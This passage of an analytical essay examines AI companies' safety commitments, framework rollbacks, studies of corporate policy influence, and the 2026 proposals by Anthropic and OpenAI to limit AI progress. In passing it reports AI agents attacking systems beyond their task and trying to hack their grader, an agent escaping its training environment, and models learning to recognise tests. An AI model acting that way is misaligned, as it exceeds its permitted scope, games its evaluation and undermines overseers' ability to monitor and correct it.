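Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in their abstract and 22.9 percent in their results, but only the lower figure fits the scores they report. This commitment had three questions, so the 16 companies could have earned 48 points in total. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two points each, and Google and Amazon can have earned only one each, which makes 8 points, or about 17 percent.

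A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good security that it prefers not to describe. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Some high scores are just as hard to interpret. Companies averaged 92.2 percent on labelling AI-made images and sound, partly because those with no such products got the points automatically. Every company got the point for reporting what its models can do, but companies would also report this to market their models.

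The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed anything. A company that was already testing its models in 2022 and still tested them in 2024 got the points even if the commitment had made no difference. King and Lenox could compare chemical companies inside and outside Responsible Care, but this study covers only companies that signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require a public report after, say, six months on what each company did to fulfil them.

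At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further, promising to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. By the following spring, most of the large American developers had published a framework, but several signatories had not. xAI published a draft in time and said it would finish it within three months, but did not finish it until August.

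Google had published a framework, but in March 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public about three weeks before it published a safety report on the model. It said the release was experimental. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. The public could use the model during those weeks even though Google called it experimental, so a reader should check whether a promise applies when people first get access to a product or only when the company declares it finished.

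### Frameworks that loosen

AI companies write their own safety commitments, and several allow weaker safeguards if competitors are less careful. In its October 2024 framework, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. Before using it, the company would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce its adjustment, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them.

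There is a reasonable argument for these clauses. If a rival is already selling a model that can help someone make a virus, a careful company protects few people by holding back its own, and it loses money and influence. But the clauses also make each company's promise depend on the others'. Suppose five developers each have a 10 percent chance of abandoning a safeguard in a given year for their own reasons. Without such clauses, each promise has a 90 percent chance of lasting the year. If every developer follows the first one to drop the safeguard, that chance falls to 59 percent. The real clauses permit a company to follow but don't require it to, so the true figure would fall between the two.

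Companies have also revised their promises. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for the model so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with broad access who steals the weights. The company may have concluded that the old standard was unrealistic, but the timing is bad, because a promise is most useful when the company is about to release a product it covers. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks and left it to the company's usage rules.

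The largest retreat came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it could show that its safeguards were adequate. It adopted a more flexible policy of public risk reports and safety goals, arguing that one company stopping would not help if less careful competitors carried on. Four months later it published its proposal for federal regulation.

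A sincere company in a race might drop a promise it cannot sustain alone and ask the government to impose the same promise on everyone. An opportunistic company might also drop an expensive commitment and ask for a law, but to improve its reputation. Their requests should differ, because a company that still believes in the promise it dropped should insist that the law include it.

Anthropic's record on this is mixed because its framework treats a power to block releases as optional. Anthropic could address this doubt by supporting only laws that include that power. OpenAI's blueprint omits it, so the law it proposes would leave OpenAI as free to follow a careless rival as OpenAI's own framework does.

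Participation in government reviews needs similar care. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary federal review of new models, in the same month as the freeze on Anthropic's models. A company that volunteered then may have been protecting its next launch. The agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic made with the federal testing institute in August 2024 are better evidence of willingness, because their launches faced no such threat at the time. Handing over models that a company uses only internally, or delaying a launch because of what the testers found, would be stronger evidence.

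### Research on influence

Researchers have tried to study corporate influence on AI policy more systematically, but their work is more useful for finding where companies might have influence than for measuring how much they have.

Wei and colleagues interviewed experts in early 2024, none of whom worked at the time for a company developing general-purpose models. Besides agenda-setting, the ways the experts said industry influences policy included direct advocacy (in 13 of the 17 interviews), influence over academic research (10), control of information (9), and the status of technology executives and influence over the media (7 each). Only three experts discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run already cost a billion dollars. Most did not think US policy was already captured.

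Interviewees also gave several explanations for why companies ask for rules. One thought some companies sincerely put public safety first. A former congressional staffer suspected that large companies want to turn their existing practices into law, so that they avoid new spending and their competitors have to catch up.

These numbers reflect what experts perceived. The interviewers showed them a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some of their answers. The 15 mentions of agenda-setting do not mean that it has more effect than advocacy. Wei and colleagues also write that many companies support regulation in public but much less in private, citing news reports, including one by Perrigo. A reader who treats the paper and the news reports as separate evidence may be counting the same evidence twice.

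In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles. They drew 25 from a collection that researchers had shared in a discussion group and sampled the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. They checked the articles against a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to bribery, and found 249 instances. Industry arguments also came up often. The most common, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 percent of the articles.

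The choice of articles had a large effect on the results. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the researchers' collection and 3 percent of those from Reuters. The articles were also difficult to judge. Two people read each of the 100 articles, and before discussing them, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 and had none in common for 35. They then reached agreement by going through the evidence together. This can correct mistakes, but it doesn't show that another pair would reach the same answers.

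The definition is also very broad. The list includes breaking existing laws, exaggerating what a technology can do, and governments repeating industry arguments. All of these may be bad, but a company that breaks a privacy law has not necessarily shaped that law. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether the mechanisms changed any regulation. Their list is useful for showing where to look for capture, but its 249 instances are not 249 cases of capture as Carpenter and Moss define it.

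US agencies usually invite public comments when they consider new rules, and critics fear that companies can overwhelm officials with technical evidence that nobody else can match. A third study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), tested this using 2,664 comments on 40 federal requests concerning AI. It compared the sources that businesses cited with those cited by other groups.

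In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual companies, so some companies may be leaving the detailed argument to their associations. About half of business comments cited the company's own work, but other groups cited their own work at similar rates.

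Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. But they counted citations and did not test whether officials acted on the comments. A frontier developer may need few citations, because officials know it has data nobody else has seen. It can also present those data in a private meeting, where rivals and critics cannot check them. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed suggested making officials disclose their meetings with lobbyists, but expected this to help only slightly.

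## A full assessment: the 2026 proposals to limit the pace of AI

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI moved from asking for tests and audits to proposing limits on how fast AI improves. Such a limit could hurt its proposers far more than an audit would, or it could protect their lead for years, so the proposals are worth putting through the whole procedure. They are mostly essays rather than draft laws, so they have fewer definitions to check and larger gaps.

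### What the companies proposed

On September 9, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national safety rules and for shared standards on when developers should slow down or stop. Three days later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out a fuller plan and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

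His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the same kind of access that employees have. They would check training methods as well as finished models, and report incidents.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

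Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei does not want to halt training. He thinks even an extra year or two spent making models reliably do what people intend could greatly reduce the danger.

OpenAI followed on September 21 with *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (2026), which called for international standards under American leadership, with common measurements and ways to report incidents. Two months later its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on common limits, based on a score called perplexity and on other measurements. Developers would not cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

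Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

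On the same day, Amodei outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own scores, listed three drawbacks of this measure and offered to work on shared measures.

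### How perplexity works

A language model first learns by predicting text, in a stage called pretraining. The text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts the text, and lower is better.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens that actually come next. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means the model did as well as if it had been choosing each time among four equally likely tokens. Developers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called loss, which here is about 1.39.

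GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be.

| OpenAI's loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
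|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | 37% |
| 0.76 (first open mathematical problems) | 2.1 | 47% |
| 0.69 (middle of Pachocki's range) | 2.0 | 50% |

The differences look tiny, and nobody could have predicted from them what each model would be able to do. But the loss has recently been falling much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take two years and nine months at the old rate, and less than five months at the new one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI tested its models on a fairly small amount of text, which weakens the evidence. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the measurement itself may have produced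 the shape of the curve.

One clear advantage of perplexity over the compute thresholds in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act is that a model's loss stays the same however little compute its developer needed to build it.

### Kaplan's objections

The first objection is that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs and can make it much more capable without changing the loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss near 0.904, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on a general index of capability, according to figures The Rupture Brief takes from Kaplan. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that a later model, o3, reached 149 with roughly the same loss.

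Mowshowitz notes that pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A 2023 agreement among developers to stop slightly above GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until the end of 2025. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had already raised the same problem with laws that assume progress comes from larger pretraining runs.

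According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan also notes that each company measures loss on its own code, so nobody can compare the scores. Using a shared text would not be enough, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give the word "regulation" a one-in-four chance of coming next. If the first model treats the word as a single token, its perplexity on that word is 4. If the second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2, although it predicted the word no better. Dividing the total loss by the number of letters instead of tokens would remove this difference, but a company that picks its own text could still pick an easy one.

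The third objection is that developers who reached the limit could put their effort into reinforcement learning, which Anthropic thinks "may be a more dangerous path". A model that learns by earning high scores may learn to get them in ways nobody wanted, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident did try to hack their grader. Lorica also mentions that companies might spend the wait finding better training methods and then advance quickly when the limit rose.

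Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* offers a rough estimate of how much progress would continue under a limit. It comp ​ares open-weight reasoning models with similar perplexity and finds that they improved 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight models overall. At that rate, a year's progress would take about 23 months, with a margin of error from 16 to 34 months. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. Still, a delay of that size would be worth having, though it would be far from a halt.

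Kaplan also has a possible commercial motive. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple limit on perplexity per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the line. Kaplan's objections are still right, but they are less damaging to Pachocki's proposal than they first appear, because Pachocki wanted other measurements alongside perplexity. If those included tests of the finished model, much of the first objection would no longer apply.

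### Six verdicts

| Question | OpenAI's capability limits | Anthropic's pacing plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains if the leaders keep their places? | Constrains the proposer | Cannot be told |
| Who would be outside? | Constrains the proposer | Constrains the proposer |
| Who measures? | Cannot be told | Cannot be told |
| What happens when a developer passes a limit? | Cannot be told | Cannot be told |
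| Which other laws would have to yield? | Cannot be told | Constrains the proposer |
| What has the company already given up? | Constrains the proposer | Constrains the proposer |

Adding these up would be a mistake, because a proposal that constrains its author on five questions is still worthless if breaking the rule has no consequences.

### Who gains if the leaders keep their places

OpenAI proposes a ceiling and Anthropic a speed limit, with opposite effects on competition. Suppose the leading company scores 100 on a scale of ability, a rival scores 80, and both gain 20 points a year, so the rival is one year behind. A ceiling at 110 stops the leader after six months, and the rival catches up a year later. A speed limit of 10 points a year for both companies keeps the gap at 20 points, but the rival needs two years instead of one to reach the leader's current level.

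A ceiling therefore constrains whoever is ahead, and OpenAI is at least close to the front. This would change if each company could pass the ceiling separately by proving that its safeguards were adequate. The company with the largest safety team would probably pass first and pull ahead again. If the ceiling rose for everyone at once, the leader would not have this advantage.

Under Amodei's September plan, frontier companies would agree to limit their rate of progress, which could preserve the existing order. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, considers Amodei sincere but thinks that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) raises the same suspicion, complaining that "frontier" works like a moat. Amodei himself says one attraction is that companies could gain time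 "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

The suspicion is fair if one speed limit applies to every frontier company. It would be unfair if companies could move at full speed until they caught up with the leader. It would also be unfair under a waiting period, because the company with the best new model would lose the most by leaving it idle. The verdict on Anthropic depends on which of these rules a law would contain.

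### Who would be outside

A laboratory well short of a limit could carry on, which is reasonable if the danger is at the frontier. Lehane wants federal rules to cover only a "handful" of well-funded laboratories and leave out startups, and he does not want the rules to become a disguised policy on open-weight models. An open-weight developer that reached the limit would be bound by it like any other developer, provided it had joined the agreement.

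An agreement among American companies would not cover Chinese developers or a government that trained its own model. Amodei leaves authoritarian countries to the third step of his proposal. In the meantime, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he supports three bills meant to hold China back, including one on chip security.

Both companies' plans would cover unreleased models at an earlier stage than the transparency reports in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do. OpenAI's limit would apply during pretraining, before there is a product to sell, because a developer can already measure loss then. Anthropic's evaluators would examine training as it happens.

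So the gaps mostly concern other parties, and both proposals constrain their authors here. An exit clause could reverse that. If members could ignore the limit as soon as an outsider passed it, a single Chinese model above the limit would free them all. Several companies' safety frameworks already contain such clauses. An agreement would be much harder to abandon if it let members move only as far as the outsider had gone, and only after third-party evaluators confirmed the outsider's progress.

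### Who measures

OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", but each company would measure it on text that only that company can see. Constantin observes that Altman and Brockman's post doesn't say who would check the results. An outside body could keep a secret collection of text, run every company's model on it and publish the scores. OpenAI's limit would then constrain OpenAI, because a company near the limit would not be scoring its own model.

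Anthropic has gone further by already starting to work with embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it, and that a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who earned a fifth of that and worked alongside Anthropic's staff would sooner or later apply to join them. Paying ten evaluators the same salary as those jobs would cost $4 million a year, less than half the compliance bill in the earlier example, so the amount is no obstacle. But if Anthropic paid the evaluators directly, they would depend on the company they were evaluating for their income.

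Employee-like access is still a serious concession, because outsiders could see problems that a company would rather keep quiet. It becomes a constraint only if Anthropic cannot end the arrangement when it dislikes a finding. A multi-year contract, money from a common fund and a right to publish without permission would be enough to make it one.

### What happens when a developer passes a limit

OpenAI has not specified the first limit. At the recent rate of progress, a company with a loss of 0.76 would reach 0.70 in under five months and 0.60 in about a year. A limit of 0.70 could therefore affect models already in preparation, while a limit of 0.60 would let a company pretrain freely for about a year and take credit for restraint.

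The conditions for lifting the limit are just as vague. Pachocki's example of a suitable milestone is a successor to the monitors that read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The example is sensible, because he also expects the present methods of checking models to get worse and models to get better at recognising tests. But somebody has to decide when the new monitor is good enough. If each developer decides for itself, it can lift the limit whenever it no longer wants to wait.

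The proposals also don't specify a penalty for crossing a limit too early. A voluntary agreement could at least require members to deposit money, as the standards body could. Amodei wants legislation, which could bring fines and court orders, but he calls his text an early outline, and a bill could turn it into anything from a reporting duty to a ban. For both proposals, the answer "cannot be told" would become a definite one if they specified a number, an outside judge of the milestone, and a penalty larger than the profit from crossing early.

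### Which other laws would have to yield

Both plans need some relief from competition law. Amodei acknowledges that some useful coordination is "legally challenging" and needs government support. The Banks–Schiff bill would provide that relief, but with too little supervision.

Amodei's November position on how a federal law should affect other laws is unusually hard on his own company. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the second essay, Amodei writes that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, with states free to go further "in most areas", and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. This is firmer than Anthropic's June framework, which would have accepted preemption of state laws in return for a strong enough federal law. "In most areas" could still allow a large exception, so a list of the areas where states must give way would confirm or overturn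 this verdict.

OpenAI's position is harder to judge. Its June blueprint would have Congress replace state frontier laws. In September, Lehane promised to keep supporting state laws until Congress acts and endorsed four more California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills. Lehane attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities, whereas OpenAI had left some of its earlier reversals without that sort of explanation. But a weaker federal law could still replace all four. OpenAI could remove the doubt by saying it would oppose any federal law weaker than the state laws being replaced.

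### What the companies have already given up

Altman and Brockman report that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". The pause followed an agent's escape from its training environment, so the company had good reason to stop anyway. Publishing its perplexity scores was a smaller but less self-interested sacrifice, since it showed competitors how fast OpenAI's pretraining was improving.

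Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Amodei said no particular security incident forced the delay. Suppose, as an invented figure, that the model would have brought in $10 billion a year. Six weeks of revenue would then be about $1.2 billion, nearly four times the maximum fine for defying a FRONTIER Act emergency order for 30 days. Even with a tenth of that revenue, the delay would be expensive.

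Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. This is a much smaller sacrifice. If the new model would make research 20 percent faster, the company would lose about three days' work by waiting.

These actions count in the companies' favour, because a company that was only talking would not delay a product. But better security also protects Anthropic's most valuable property, and Karpf points out that Amodei's worries have not delayed the sale of shares. An outside record of what each company stopped, what it kept running and for how long would show how much each one actually gave up. OpenAI's pause would count for less if its researchers simply moved to another large model in September.

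### The case for and against

The case for some kind of limit rests mainly on timing. By OpenAI's figures, pretraining is improving about seven times as fast as it did until the end of 2025, while the company's chief scientist expects the tools for checking models to get worse. Legislators usually take longer than five months to pass a law. A ceiling would affect the leading companies first and would cover models that nobody outside them has seen, which existing American laws cover poorly. Both companies have also published data that helps the other, which is significant because they compete hard.

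Critics disagree about what is wrong with the proposals. Karpf wants the government to regulate the companies and hold them liable for harm, and thinks it foolish to let them design the system. Mowshowitz supports much of Amodei's plan but considers even Anthropic's standard of safety far too low, and doubts that a company can make the race towards superintelligence safer while leading it. Others could object that a pact would slow American companies while everyone outside it carried on. All three objections have some merit, but only the first is mainly about capture, and a public regulator would largely address it.

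The Trump administration has rejected new binding rules in favour of self-regulation. One reasonable argument for waiting is that the chief scientists of two leading companies disagree about whether the proposed measure is any good, and a law passed in 2026 might lock in the wrong one for years. Voluntary standards are easier to correct. The administration's White House Accord on Super Intelligence did recommend steps similar to embedded evaluators.

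But the need for a better measure does not justify leaving the companies in charge of it. Without a law, nobody can make a holdout join, punish a member that cheats or supervise an agreement between competitors. The administration's policy therefore preserves the form of pacing that deserves the most suspicion, in which the companies choose the limit, take the measurements and decide when to move on.

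A better version would combine OpenAI's ceiling, which gives rivals a chance to catch up, with Anthropic's outside evaluators, but would give the evaluators public authority and funding that the companies could not withdraw. It would test finished models as well as measuring loss, so that companies could not use reinforcement learning to get around the limit. Congress could leave the exact limit to a regulator who could raise or lower it. Both companies have said they want mandatory rules, so a bill like this would be a fair test of how much they are willing to accept.
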